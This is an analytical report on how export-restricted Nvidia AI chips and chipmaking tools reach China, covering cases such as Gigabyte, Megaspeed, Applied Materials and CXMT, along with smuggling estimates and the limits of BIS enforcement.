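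Gigabyte declined to tell Bloomberg who had bought the rack. On 30 November, three days after Bloomberg published its story, Liu told a press conference that the company had traced the serial numbers to its Malaysian shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. He did not name the customer. Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026), a weak source, adds that the customer was not one of the seven companies Washington had blacklisted the week before.

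Gigabyte says it does not know how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai and has asked the customer to explain. Such equipment often passes through several intermediaries, so the customer may have sold it to someone else who sent it to Shanghai.

The export permits could do little about this. An official who approves a shipment to Malaysia decides whether the Malaysian buyer may have the goods, and this buyer apparently received them. Since July 2025 Malaysia has also required a permit to export American AI chips, but a smuggler can avoid the requirement by not declaring the chips.

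The anti-diversion agreement was meant to restrict what the buyer did after the sale, and it gave Gigabyte grounds to cut off a customer who broke it, but no way to detect a breach. Nothing in Gigabyte's account suggests that anyone visited the customer to check that the rack was still there. Gigabyte believes it kept sending the same customer small shipments, and says it will stop if it finds a breach. According to Newsbricks, it also plans to look more closely at buyers' origins and shareholders. Those checks would help expose a disguised Chinese buyer, but not a genuine Malaysian buyer willing to resell.

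The serial number made the rack traceable, but only after the rack was in China and its owner had written the number down. Gigabyte could have used the number earlier by asking its customer, a few months after delivery, to show the rack running in Malaysia. Another company at the site, Shanghai Kezhan, disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips and model names that began with a Gigabyte prefix, but it gave no serial numbers, so those servers are much harder to trace.

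Loan records can contain details about servers that smugglers would normally hide, because lenders need to identify their collateral. Shanghai Kezhan borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a Shanghai leasing firm that belongs to a local government agency, and the loan papers described a server with Blackwell chips. The lender evidently did not object to the chips. American investigators could search for more such records, but they would find only hardware that someone had used to raise money.

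### Small shipments to Hong Kong

Most of the onward sales in trade records are much smaller. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit funded mostly by the US government, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one server with Hopper chips.

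Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, are the dominant buyers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million of chips in one day in March 2025. C4ADS describes a consistent pattern of chip movement, but if the $13.4 million total includes that day, nearly two-thirds of it came from one day's trading.

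Some of the chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, where testing plants give traders a plausible reason to send them. Some high-value shipment records lack a weight or freight cost and have suspiciously round prices. Careless clerks could also produce such records, so they are a reason to inspect a shipment but not proof of smuggling.

All Eyes on Wagner's *China gets NVIDIA GPU for the AI race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025) had already found that a Vietnamese company with links to China's Etron Global sent ELB 24 of Nvidia's older A100 AI chips in two shipments in July and October 2024. The two groups may have used the same commercial trade data, so the overlap in their findings is weaker confirmation than it looks.

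US rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a trader in Vietnam needs an American licence to send an A100 there. Tom's Hardware is therefore wrong about the last leg when it calls this route technically legal.

### Megaspeed and Speedmatrix

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to C4ADS, which cites press reports that the company was Nvidia's largest importer in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in other companies' data centres. Megaspeed gives Chinese customers remote access to the chips, so the servers do not have to enter China. Its accusers say it also helped send servers there.

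Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of a Chinese video-game developer. In March 2023 it took its present name, and all its shares passed to a British Virgin Islands company named after Huang Le, a Chinese businesswoman also known as Alice Huang. By November 2023 she was no longer listed as a director, and her shares had gone to a company owned by a Singaporean businessman, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report.

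Megaspeed grew very quickly after it changed its name. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* found that its Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, mostly from the American branch of a Chinese company. IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners* names Megaspeed as a customer of Aivres Systems, a California company indirectly owned by the Chinese group Inspur. The United States put Inspur, but not Aivres, on the Entity List in March 2023.

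The Information alleges that a network including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix helped move around 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation. The alleged total is more than a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, which is about 660,000 H100 equivalents (*Diversion and resale*, 2026). The implied price of about $31,000 a chip is plausible, but the total is well above Megaspeed's recorded imports. Unless Megaspeed bought much more in 2026, other companies must have supplied much of the hardware.

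Some of the evidence concerns servers that investigators cannot account for. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* reports that in December 2025 Bloomberg pointed to a gap between the hardware Megaspeed had imported and the data-centre capacity it had declared. Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's Indonesian unit in early 2026 at Washington's request and found unused racks but no Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times' *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens*. Shipping records show that the unit had imported Nvidia hardware. The missing machines may have gone to China, but Megaspeed could also have stored them or moved them to another country.

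Megaspeed also has ties to the Shanghai data centre where the GB300 rack turned up. In 2024 it showed investors a picture of that project, describing it as Megaspeed's largest data centre without naming the country. Shanghai Shuoyao, which pledged the rack, says it provides services to Megaspeed but calls the relationship ordinary commercial cooperation. Megaspeed's former parent, 7Road, owns a sixth of Shanghai Kezhan. A Tokyo company that Alice Huang controls, according to the Chinese business publication Caixin, owns the rest. These links do not show that any server went from Megaspeed to China, and Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia hardware to the site.

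Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It says Alice Huang left on 30 August 2025, nearly two years after she stopped being listed as a director. An employee quoted by Culper Research, a short seller that profits if the shares it bets against fall, said she was "actually still our boss". Singapore's government says she was chief executive, chairperson and a key controller.

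Singapore began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. The authorities questioned Alice Huang and withheld her passport. They suspected she had understated her role but concluded they had too little evidence of a crime. The inquiry into the company continues. Singapore also complained that it had received "limited information or assistance" from the Americans, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

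Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November 2026 that Speedmatrix was not under investigation because there was no credible evidence against it and no foreign government had made a formal request. Three days later his ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

The New York Times reported that US officials believed Alice Huang was a Chinese spy recruited to influence Nvidia. Attorney General Todd Blanche said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not reached a conclusion, and Beijing called the claim unsubstantiated. The Associated Press could not reach her for comment. According to its story *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026), Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, resigned that day after reports of an affair between them raised security concerns.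 Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, saying his return posed no national security risk.

Washington added Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, to the Entity List in late November. It cited a significant risk of diversion, a much lower standard than proof in court. The listing soon led DayOne, a data-centre company that had leased 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, to tell lenders that it would end the contracts within 90 days, Hindustan Times reports. Another landlord, Bridge Data Centres, had removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian buildings in February.

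### Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries

Megaspeed's ownership would matter even if all its servers had stayed in Southeast Asia. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Country Group D:5 or Macau, wherever the buyer is located. A Tencent subsidiary in Malaysia clearly falls under this rule.

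The rule is harder to apply to Megaspeed. C4ADS says that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China but has not established who they are. The rule also depends on where the parent company has its headquarters and does not mention its owners' nationality, so even proof that Alice Huang still owned Megaspeed through an offshore company might not settle whether Megaspeed's suppliers needed licences.

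For about a year, some sellers doubted that the 2023 licence requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips worldwide and moved the 2023 requirement into the same section of the EAR. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. A seller could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement had also lapsed, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) says that companies asked BIS about this.

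BIS replied on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers was older than the AI Diffusion Rule and had remained in force throughout. On 17 June, BIS added in its *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) that the guidance also covered servers and other products containing the chips.

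BIS was more lenient about chips that Chinese subsidiaries already had. Genuine data-centre operators that otherwise follow the rules may keep using and servicing them until further notice. Hogan Lovells interprets this as covering chips that arrived without a valid licence (*BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). Ordering operators to switch the chips off would have punished some who had misunderstood BIS's announcement, but letting them stay on also benefits buyers who knew they needed a licence.

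A person in the supply chain told Reuters that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries had bought hundreds of thousands of chips that year, according to *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026). That number is uncertain and may be too high, since it comes from one unnamed source. Nvidia said the guidance made no difference to it because the Commerce Department had already notified it of the requirement by letter. If Nvidia followed that letter, most of the chips presumably came through server makers and resellers, or from its rival AMD, which did not answer Reuters' questions.

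Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, argued that the guidance left another gap because TSMC no longer had to check carefully whether the advanced chips it makes are for Chinese shell companies. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) gives a milder version, that BIS had not made clear whether it was enforcing its due-diligence rule for chip manufacturers. BIS extended an application deadline under that rule in 2026, so it seems to regard the rule as still in force, but the extension doesn't show whether BIS is checking TSMC's compliance.

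The guidance also did not stop a non-Chinese company from buying chips and renting them to Chinese customers, a practice that BIS restricted in November 2026.

### Chips inside university contracts

C4ADS also found restricted chips in Chinese government procurement records. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) reports that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 of them between July 2025 and mid-January 2026, for about $1.7 million. That is fewer than the 72 in the Shanghai rack. C4ADS thinks the real number bought is almost certainly higher, because it counted only chips named in the available documents.

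The chips are easy to miss because they are often a small part of a large order. One contract for a medical AI platform at Peking University combined an Nvidia network switch, a Dell storage unit and a Huawei server in a single lot. A state telecommunications institute bought four A100s for a "communications management platform" from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor. Many of the sellers are regional resellers, so there is another company between the buyer and whoever imported the chips.

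These records show who has restricted chips more clearly than how the chips arrived. Shanghai Maritime University, for example, sought two A800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market and could lawfully sell there until late 2023, so a reseller might still have some in stock. In 2024, Reuters also found Chinese organisations buying servers with restricted chips through local resellers, but it could not establish whether the resellers had acquired them before the rules tightened.

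## How does chipmaking equipment reach restricted Chinese plants?

Chipmaking machines are much harder to smuggle than servers. Between 2016 and 2020 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, bought 180 machines from the American toolmaker Applied Materials for about $1.4 billion, or nearly $8 million each, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*. The maker usually customises a machine for a particular plant or installs it there, so it knows where the machine went. The plant needs spare parts and engineers for as long as the machine runs, and a buyer who got the machine through a false declaration would have trouble asking the maker for either.

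In the best-documented cases, the seller knew who was buying, and nobody hid the machine or the customer. The dispute was over whether the sale needed an American licence, which depends mainly on whether the buyer is on the Entity List and which country's rules cover the machine.

### Applied Materials and the Korean route

Applied Materials makes ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon to change how it conducts electricity. It built the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC, where they were combined with an enclosure and a wafer-handling unit that came from Asia through Singapore. The modules fell under 3B991, a US export-control entry for less sensitive equipment, and Applied had not needed a licence for most of the tools it had sold to SMIC.

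In spring 2020 Applied's trade-compliance staff expected the US government to restrict some Chinese customers over military ties. They began planning a "dual-build" process, in which the company would start each machine in Gloucester and finish it in South Korea. On 25 September BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send these machines to SMIC, because of the risk of military use. The next day a manager told employees to go into "hyper drive" on Korea. BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

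Until then, Applied's Korean subsidiary had mainly refurbished used implanters. Applied expanded its Korean site and a local contractor's, then sent over partly built modules with the parts to complete them. Workers in Korea assembled and tested most of the modules before shipping them to SMIC. They stored one type and shipped it without changing it. Applied kept shipping new implanters to all its other customers from Gloucester.

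Equipment for 54 implanters, worth $118.5 million, reached SMIC this way between March 2021 and June 2022. BIS also charged Applied with two attempted shipments, bringing the total to 56 violations involving equipment worth $126.25 million.

Applied had sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester, but BIS was slow to decide and SMIC was in a hurry. A manager wrote in January 2021 that SMIC had "several of our competitors knocking on their door". The compliance staff concluded that machines finished in Korea needed no licence, because the work there had "substantially transformed" them into foreign goods. In most cases a foreign-made machine is outside the EAR if no more than 25% of it is controlled American content and no foreign direct product rule applies. The staff gave great weight to the hours of labour in Korea. Applied's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, but employees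 manually overrode the block when a shipment passed their checklist.

BIS replied that substantial transformation is a customs law concept that does not appear in the EAR. Applied had started building each machine in the United States to fill an order from SMIC, and nearly all the parts, including foreign ones, had shipped from Gloucester. The work in Korea added little besides labour, which does not count. The machines were therefore still American when they left Korea, so the 25% test, which covers only foreign-made goods, did not apply.

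The ruling on assembly in a third country is fairly narrow. An American product does not become foreign-made through further assembly and testing abroad if that work adds few or no parts from outside the United States. BIS did not say how many foreign parts would be enough. Wiggin and Dana's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* advises companies to consider whether a product they finish abroad is "sufficiently 'foreign'" to escape the stricter treatment of American products. An implanter built in Korea mainly from Asian parts would have been easier to defend as foreign-made in 2021. It might now need a licence anyway, because the foreign direct product rules that BIS added for equipment in December 2024 cover some foreign-made tools for China.

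Applied admitted the violations and agreed in February 2026 to pay $252.5 million, twice the value of the shipments. This was the legal maximum and the second-highest penalty in BIS's history, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The company must also conduct two audits of its chipmaking equipment exports to China. BIS imposed a three-year export ban but suspended it on the condition that Applied pays and completes the audits.

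Applied Materials (2026) said it made the shipments because it had misunderstood the regulations, and BIS accepted that it had. The company had sought more than 100 licences for SMIC between 2020 and 2022, which suggests that it meant to comply. But it also designed the Korean process around one customer and sped it up as soon as BIS restricted that customer.

The fine equals less than four days of Applied's 2022 revenue. The company had estimated that losing all of SMIC's business would cost it more than $1 billion a year. The suspended export ban is probably the stronger deterrent, since about 90% of Applied's revenue came from abroad. The penalty came more than three and a half years after the last delivery and leaves the implanters in SMIC's plants.

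### Unlisted affiliates and older plants

After BIS listed SMIC, Applied also kept selling to SMIC affiliates that were not on the list, which covers only the companies it names. BIS mentioned these sales in its order but did not charge Applied over them.

The affiliate may need a licence to hand the machine to its parent, because the controls cover transfers within China as well as exports. A company may also need one to move a machine it bought for a plant that makes ordinary chips to one that makes advanced chips, even if it bought the machine lawfully. Customs officers don't see these transfers because the machine crosses no border. Evidence that a machine has moved doesn't by itself show a violation, since the Bureau of Industry and Security does not count it as a transfer when a company stores a machine in a warehouse and later installs it in the plant named at the time of export.

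BIS relies on sellers to notice signs that equipment may be going to a restricted plant. Its 2024 red flags include an order for advanced-chip equipment from a plant that makes older chips, and a new customer whose managers or lead engineers overlap with those of a company on the Entity List. Another is a plant physically connected to one that makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two buildings as a single plant unless the exporter can show that the one making older chips is not involved in advanced production.

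A company can also upgrade the older plant itself. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, has a Shanghai plant, Fab 6, whose website describes 28- and 22-nanometre technology. Reuters reported in March 2026 that the company was developing a far more advanced 7-nanometre process there, with help from the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier. Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent letters in April ordering toolmakers to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second plant, believed to be under construction. The recipients reportedly included the leading American toolmakers, Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA.

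Such letters are quicker than a new regulation, but they bind only the companies that receive them. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, said the letters would have no effect unless they also covered the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. The Applied ruling helps regulators control machines whose production began in the United States, but not necessarily those an American company builds abroad from foreign parts. Hua Hong might also buy replacements from foreign or Chinese suppliers.

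BIS can monitor older plants more closely, as it does under a 2024 licence exception. The exception lets certain restricted plants buy less advanced equipment if the exporter notifies BIS 45 days before shipping, reports the installation within 30 days, and confirms every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. Only one company qualified when BIS published the exception.

### The Affiliates Rule

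BIS tried to end the special treatment of unlisted subsidiaries on 29 September 2025 by issuing the Affiliates Rule. Under the rule, a foreign company faces the same licence requirements as its listed owners if they hold 50% or more of it. The rule covers owners on the Entity List, a separate list of military end users, and parts of the Treasury's sanctions list.

BIS adds the stakes together, so a chip plant is covered if two companies on the Entity List own 30% and 20% of it, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*. Stakes held through intermediate companies count too. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest ones apply to the plant, even if they come from the owner with the smaller stake. Any foreign direct product rule that applies to an owner also applies to the plant, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains, so the Affiliates Rule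 could affect foreign-made machines as well as American ones.

The rule depends on ownership rather than control, so a listed company that owns 49% of a plant and appoints its whole board does not automatically bring the plant under the rule, although an exporter should ask more questions. If an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but not how much, it must find out or apply for a licence.

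The rule was in force for about six weeks. The United States and China agreed a trade truce on 30 October 2025, under which Washington suspended the rule and Beijing suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. The US suspension began on 10 November 2025 and was due to end on 9 November 2026.

In September 2026 the two governments extended the truce, and on 9 November BIS published a further suspension of the rule through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule had been due to take effect again on 10 November. BIS left the rule's text unchanged and postponed considering the public comments on it. Unless BIS acts again, the rule will automatically take effect when the new suspension ends.

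Until then, a seller may treat an unlisted subsidiary as a separate company, though it must still heed other warning signs. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) says the duty to investigate partial ownership also continues during the suspension, but this is doubtful because the suspension amends the part of the EAR that contains the red flags, including the one on partial ownership. A careful exporter would investigate anyway, since an order placed in December may not ship until after the rule returns.

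### Japanese and Dutch machines

In 2021, Applied Materials' rivals for SMIC's business were non-American, and Applied believed they could quickly supply most of what Applied sold. Japanese and Dutch toolmakers still have an advantage over American ones because BIS's 2024 equipment rules largely exempt exporters in Japan and the Netherlands.

The exemption does not cover everything Japanese and Dutch companies export. For the most sensitive machines, the exporter must be located in an exempt country or one with equivalent controls, and it may not have its headquarters or ultimate parent company in Country Group D:5 or Macau. A Japanese toolmaker qualifies when it ships from Japan, but generally not when it ships from a factory in Malaysia. The exemption does not apply to American machines, which need the same licence whether they are shipped from the United States or the Netherlands.

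In practice, what a Chinese plant may buy from Japan or the Netherlands depends largely on Japanese and Dutch rules. ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography (printing circuit patterns onto wafers with light), may not sell China its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. Sales of the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet light, face some limits, but ASML can still sell older models such as the NXT:1980Di, introduced in 2015. Such machines cost up to €60 million each. ASML shipped about €7.2 billion of lithography equipment to China in the four quarters before September 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *China hortet ASML-Technik*, which summarises a Financial Times report.

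A plant can use an older machine to make more advanced chips than the machine's design suggests by exposing each layer several times, which is called multi-patterning. This slows production and causes more defects, but a plant with enough machines and government backing may accept both. According to AI Frontiers, Japanese law also gives the government less power than the US government has to stop exports to particular companies.

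BIS generally considers a licence application case by case when the restricted chipmaker could get an equivalent machine that needs no American licence. This spares some American toolmakers from losing orders to foreign rivals for no benefit, but it also means that looser foreign rules can determine what American companies may sell. Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would end the exemptions if Japan and the Netherlands did not tighten their own controls.

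### Keeping installed machines running

American toolmakers are not allowed to service equipment at Chinese plants that make advanced chips. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are allowed to do so, even where they could no longer sell the same machine. Both companies keep full-time staff at customers' plants to calibrate the machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Servicing in China can bring in up to a quarter of a toolmaker's income.

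Some experts believe advanced Chinese plants would lose the use of these machines within a year if the foreign companies left. ChinaTalk thinks a complete halt is unlikely, because most of the companies' engineers in China are locally hired Chinese staff or subcontractors. If ASML withdrew, a chipmaker could hire them directly, probably at higher pay. ASML also sends some specialists from abroad for difficult repairs, who would be harder to replace.

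Parts are a bigger problem than labour. A deep-ultraviolet lithography machine periodically needs a new laser, usually from Cymer, which ASML owns, or Gigaphoton of Japan. A ban on ASML's engineers might not stop those companies from delivering lasers. If they also stopped deliveries, the Chinese company RSLaser might be able to supply some lasers, and unauthorised vendors already sell copies of many parts. A servicing ban would therefore probably reduce output and raise costs before it closed any plants. The effect would be greatest in lithography, because Chinese etching and deposition machines are already close to what advanced production needs.

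US servicing rules also depend on what the supplier knows. BIS tells companies to be suspicious if they cannot establish that a machine entered China with the right licence, or if someone has since modified it for more advanced work. A supplier that repairs a machine despite either warning sign can break the law even if it had no part in the original sale.

### Why CXMT is not on the Entity List

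CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, has used several of these openings. It stockpiled ASML's deep-ultraviolet machines and bought equipment from Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. American suppliers need licences to equip CXMT's production of advanced memory, but the company is not on the Entity List. Adding it would extend the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR at every CXMT site BIS listed.

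BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List in December 2024 but left off the Chinese memory maker CXMT. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which earned 45% of its revenue in China. Japan's exemption from US controls on foreign-made equipment would have protected much of what Tokyo Electron ships from Japan, but listing CXMT could still have affected machines with enough American content and put pressure on the Japanese government to adopt similar restrictions.

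In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding CXMT to the list, along with the AI company DeepSeek and more than 100 others. The Commerce Department did not publish the additions because the administration wanted to avoid tension with Beijing, sources told Reuters for a June 2026 report (Republic World, *US Holds Off Blacklisting DeepSeek, CXMT And Over 100 Chinese Firms*). The Bureau of Industry and Security would not explain the delay. In November 2026 it added seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, but still did not add CXMT (Eastland and Diaz, *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*). The reasons for leaving CXMT off the list seem to have changed from Japan's commercial interests to relations with China.

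The Affiliates Rule would not fill this gap. It extends restrictions from listed companies to their subsidiaries, so it does not cover a company with no listed owners.

CXMT is on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases. A version of the list that was briefly public in February 2026 omitted the company, but it was back on the list in June, according to UNN's *China's CXMT is suing the Pentagon over its inclusion on the "blacklist"*. CXMT sued in August, saying that it makes memory only for commercial and civilian use. It can afford both the lawsuit and chipmaking equipment. Its revenue rose nearly tenfold to 150 billion yuan ($22 billion) in the first half of 2026, as Zhang and Tao (2026) reported in *CXMT sues US Defense Department over blacklist to protect business interests* for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

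Estimates differ on how long CXMT's stock of equipment will last. In the analysis that AI Frontiers cited, the stock for HBM lasts through 2026 or 2027, which suggests that CXMT would then struggle to expand production or make newer generations. The Financial Times reported in September that CXMT and YMTC, China's largest maker of flash memory, had enough ASML machines for three years of planned expansion, or until about 2029.

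The two estimates are compatible because the first covers all the equipment for HBM and the second covers only lithography. CXMT could have plenty of lithography machines and still run short of tools for etching or stacking memory. But Chinese suppliers are furthest behind in lithography, so the stockpile covers the machines CXMT would find hardest to replace. If BIS listed the company in 2027, the listing would probably first affect its supply of American parts and other tools.

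## How much gets through, and why is so little stopped?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of China's total AI computing power. Smuggling would be a useful supplement to legal imports and domestic chips at the low end of the range, but China's main source at the high end. The estimate excludes chips in foreign data centres that Chinese customers use remotely.

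### Counting from both ends

Smugglers have to get chips out of a legitimate supply chain and then find buyers for them in China. Epoch AI estimated each step separately and combined the two estimates.

For the first, it added up the diversions that indictments and press investigations alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100 equivalents. Two cases, the server maker Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of that total. The Megaspeed figure is an inference. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has shown that the other 50,000 are in China.

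Epoch AI then reduced the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. Its middle assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that about 25% of smuggling is detected. This gives an estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 detected ones remained after the reductions. With the same 130,000, a detection rate of 80% would give a total of only about 165,000, and a rate of 10% would give 1.3 million. Epoch AI considers both rates possible, though one of its notes puts the upper limit at 60%, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

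The second estimate starts with the sellers in China. For 2024 Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 significant dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. Taking the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives:

75 dealers × 1,560 chips ≈ 117,000 chips

Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI also assumed that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these dealers. This method gives 700,000 H100 equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

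Averaging the estimates produced a narrower range than either alone. The narrower range is justified if the two estimates' errors are largely independent, but some of the same cases appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

The dealer figures came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a total stock of around 100,000 H100s, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable. ChinaTalk also built its estimate on the CNAS work. The three estimates are close, but they share so much material that their agreement is only modest confirmation.

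| Source | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips (20,000 to 800,000) |
| ChinaTalk | Smuggling through 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Smuggling through 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| C4ADS | Shipments and purchases found in records, 2023 to January 2026 | $15.1 million |

Epoch AI's figures for Super Micro work out to about $18,000 per H100 equivalent. At that price, 660,000 H100 equivalents would cost almost $12 billion, nearly 800 times what C4ADS found. The two results are compatible because C4ADS counted only documented chips. Its count is a minimum and is little help in estimating how many shipments left no record. Epoch AI's 282,000 is not a minimum in the same sense, because most of the allegations behind it remain unproven.

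A newer calculation uses trade statistics, so it doesn't depend on a guess about detection rates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion gap would buy nearly 180,000 H100 equivalents at the same price. Smuggling could explain the gap, since traders have a reason to hide restricted servers from Malaysian customs, but selling them is legal in China. However, trade statistics from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a free-trade zone, and not every server contains restricted chips.

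No comparable estimate exists for loose HBM. The nearest is Epoch AI's modelled figure of 80,000 Huawei chips with smuggled memory in 2026.

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in about three months. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), an Nvidia spokesperson dismissed attempts to cobble together data centres from smuggled products. Nvidia argued that data centres need service and support, which it provides only for authorised products. The lack of support may lower the value of a smuggled chip, but dealers could still charge 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, so their customers evidently expected the chips to work. In making this argument, Nvidia did not dispute any particular count of smuggled chips.

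### What investigators must prove

BIS can fine a company for shipping without a required licence even if the company had misread the rules, as Applied Materials had. Diversion of servers is harder to punish because, when a lawful foreign buyer sends them on to China, the manufacturer is usually liable only if it had "knowledge" that this would happen.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness if a seller consciously disregards facts it has or deliberately avoids learning more. A manufacturer that ships hundreds of servers to a company with no data centre could therefore be liable even if it never saw a Chinese address. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

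The reseller knows most about a diversion but is usually abroad, where American investigators have limited powers. They can reach the manufacturer more easily, but it can often say that the reseller deceived it, and sometimes this is true.

### Visits to the buyer

BIS finds out what happened to a shipment mainly by visiting the buyer. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) describes the process. Specialists choose risky shipments from licence applications, shipping records and intelligence. An export control officer then visits the buyer, either before the goods leave the United States, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, or after they arrive, to confirm that the goods are there and being used properly. The specialist rates the result as favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A bad result should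 put the buyer on a watch list or lead to an investigation.

In the 2024 fiscal year, BIS approved 174 follow-up visits for nearly 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong, or about one for every 10,000. Most of those exports were ordinary goods that needed no licence, so the ratio understates coverage of controlled goods. A more serious problem is that 99 of the 642 visits BIS approved between 2020 and 2024 were still open when the auditors looked. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and specialists had left the other 76 without a final rating past the deadline, half of them for more than a year. As a result, BIS failed to add the Chinese companies from 13 unsatisfactory checks to its watch list.

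BIS managers learned of all this from the auditors. Their database cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, so a supervisor has to open the records one by one. BIS accepted the recommendations and plans to replace the system.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and officers stationed abroad did about 88% of them. There were only 11 of those officers in 2025, according to a bill summarised on Congress.wiki. If that is right, each made almost 150 checks, or about three a week, often across several countries. An officer with that schedule can count servers in a warehouse but has little time to test whether they work.

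### Agents, money and interference

Kessler (2026) told Congress in July, in *FY27 BIS Budget*, that the enforcement unit of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had $122 million and 299 positions for the year, with 25 officials overseas. The overseas figure is about twice the number of officers in the bill, and may include other staff or posts that BIS added later. Fewer than 200 of the unit's employees are special agents, the investigators who build cases. In 2025 each was handling an average of 26 cases and 19 leads, according to the *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025).

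AI chips are only part of BIS's enforcement work. In the 2025 fiscal year, it also obtained convictions of people who sent guns to Mexico, aircraft parts to Venezuela and a precision grinding machine to Russia.

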